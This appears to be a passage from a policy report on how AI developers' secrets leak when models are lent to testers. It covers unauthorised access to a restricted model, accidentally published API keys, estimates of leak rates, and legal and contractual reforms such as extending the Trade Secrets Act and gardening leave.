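The closest case to a leak by contractor staff happened at Anthropic. In April 2026, on the day the company announced its Mythos model, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic had meant to limit Mythos to about 40 companies. The group hadn't used it for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg broke the story.

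Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems. The vendor worked for Anthropic, not a government, so the case isn't evidence about how agencies manage their contractors. It does show that a promise of secrecy gives little protection if the secrecy depends on nobody guessing an address. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly concluded that a developer takes a risk when it restricts a model through vendors instead of technical controls.

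The government's nearest equivalent was an accidental leak in July 2025 by Marko Elez, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. He posted a script on the public site GitHub that contained a private key to more than four dozen models from xAI, Musk's AI company (Dissent (2025), in *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI*). A security firm that scans GitHub for such mistakes noticed it. Geek News Central's *A DOGE employee inadvertently published a private API key for xAI* (2025) counts at least 52 models, the newest only four days old. It isn't clear whether any were unreleased, and nothing suggests that Elez had the key because of a government test.

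Elez was a special government employee, a type of temporary federal employee, so the Trade Secrets Act probably covered him. But the Act doesn't punish accidental disclosures, so this would have made no difference.

Developers' own staff make the same mistake. In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives* (2025) reported that an xAI employee had left a key on GitHub for two months. The key would have let anyone query private models apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Developers weighing the risk of giving testers access should compare it with the risk their own staff already pose.

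### Why a few cases give no rate

To tell whether employees or contractors leak more, we would need to know the number of leaks in each group and how many people had access, to what and for how long. Nobody has published any of these figures for AI testing. The known cases are also a biased sample. We know about Littlejohn because newspapers printed what he stole, but if a tester quietly told a rival developer how a classifier worked, there would be no such public evidence.

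A clean record proves less than one might think. Suppose CAISSI's first 40 evaluations all passed without a leak, and that we could be sure of it. The highest leak rate that would still give such a record 5% of the time comes from

$$(1 - p)^{40} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 7\%$. A leak in one evaluation out of every 14 would therefore be compatible with the evidence, though most people would consider that rate alarming.

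The Littlejohn, Fry and Mythos cases are too few to show whether employees or contractors are safer. If 1% of employees and 2% of contractor staff leaked each year, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need to follow roughly 2,300 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 100 testers in each group, that would take about 23 years.

### Moves to rivals, and use by spies

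A developer can lose its secrets even if no one sets out to leak them. This is most likely to happen when a tester, whether an employee or a contractor, takes a job with a competitor. An NDA that lasts after the tester leaves protects the developer better than the Trade Secrets Act does, but the developer will find it hard to prove that a former tester used what she remembered.

An agency such as the NSA might also keep a model it received for testing and use it to break into foreign networks. The developer would then have lost control of its model even if no employee leaked anything. Rules about who employs the testers would not prevent this, because the agency's leaders would make the decision. Ropes & Gray suggests that developers outside the United States, in particular, may worry about submitting models to an American intelligence agency.

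The IRS again offers a comparison, because it set up a procedure for giving taxpayer information to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, even though tax law strictly limits who may see a return. ICE wanted information on more than a million people. Law & Crime reports that an appeals court found the procedure checked only whether ICE had supplied five or nine digits, and that random digits would pass. ICE could therefore get information through an official procedure, without a leak by a contractor or rogue employee.

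An FFRDC that does no intelligence work of its own might be a safer place to keep a model's weights than the NSA, but only if its contract prevents the sponsor from requesting a copy.

### Limiting what any tester can copy

A third view is that developers should focus less on who the testers are and more on limiting what testers can take away, for instance by keeping the weights on the developer's own servers or in a hardware enclave. The Mythos case gives this view some support, since the people in the chat could use the model, but the reports don't mention anyone copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

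The number of people with access may matter more than their employer, too. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each of $n$ people independently has a chance $q$ of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 95% with 3,000 people and about 2% with 20 testers. If the 20 were contractor staff who leaked twice as often, the chance would rise only to about 4%. The numbers are invented, but a developer that wants fewer leaks should probably start by asking for fewer people to have access.

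Limits on copying don't protect what testers read and remember. Someone also has to monitor the system, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have noticed the intruders before a reporter asked about them. The deepest tests may also require access that a cautious developer would disable. Still, technical limits can prevent the loss of the weights, so whether testers are employees or contractors matters mainly for protecting other secrets.

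### Possible reforms

Congress could extend the Trade Secrets Act to contractor staff. It would be simple to apply the Act's broad wording for the housing finance agency to every agency, but a very large number of people who have nothing to do with AI would then risk prosecution. An amendment limited to material that companies supply for AI tests would be fairer and might pass more easily. It should also close the gaps on private use and former staff, and protect testers who tell Congress or an inspector general about a danger.

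Without a new law, an agency could bring FFRDC researchers under the Trade Secrets Act for a limited period by formally assigning them to itself under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Federation of American Scientists recommends frequent exchanges of staff between a new FFRDC and its sponsor to improve research. But assignment would give up some of the FFRDC's advantages. The researchers would be working for the government that regulates the developer, and the FFRDC could argue that it wasn't responsible for what they did during the assignment. Assignment makes most sense for the few people who need to read a developer's most sensitive documents.

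Contracts can deal with the rest of the gap. An agency could name developers as third-party beneficiaries, ban researchers from testing models made by rivals of companies they own shares in, and require the FFRDC to carry insurance against leaks up to a fixed amount. Insurance wouldn't cover the value of a leading model, but an insurer would want to inspect the FFRDC's security before setting a price.

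To reduce the risk from testers moving to rivals, agencies and FFRDCs could pay departing testers to stay at home for six months, as finance firms do with gardening leave. The testers' knowledge would be out of date by the time they started a new job. If a team of 20 testers stayed four years on average, five would leave each year, and at a salary of $200,000 their leave would cost $500,000 a year. Civil servants would still be employees during the leave, so the Act would still apply to them. A ban on joining a competitor would be cheaper, but California, where many AI companies have their offices, does not enforce most such bans.

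None of this would stop an agency from keeping a model for intelligence work. To prevent that, the developer needs a written ban on any use except testing and, ideally, control of the servers, so that it can cut off access when the test ends.

Testing agencies could also keep a register of incidents that records how many people had access, what type of employer they worked for and what they could see. They could publish yearly totals without naming any company. Three hundred evaluations without a leak would lower the highest plausible leak rate from 7% per evaluation to about 1%.
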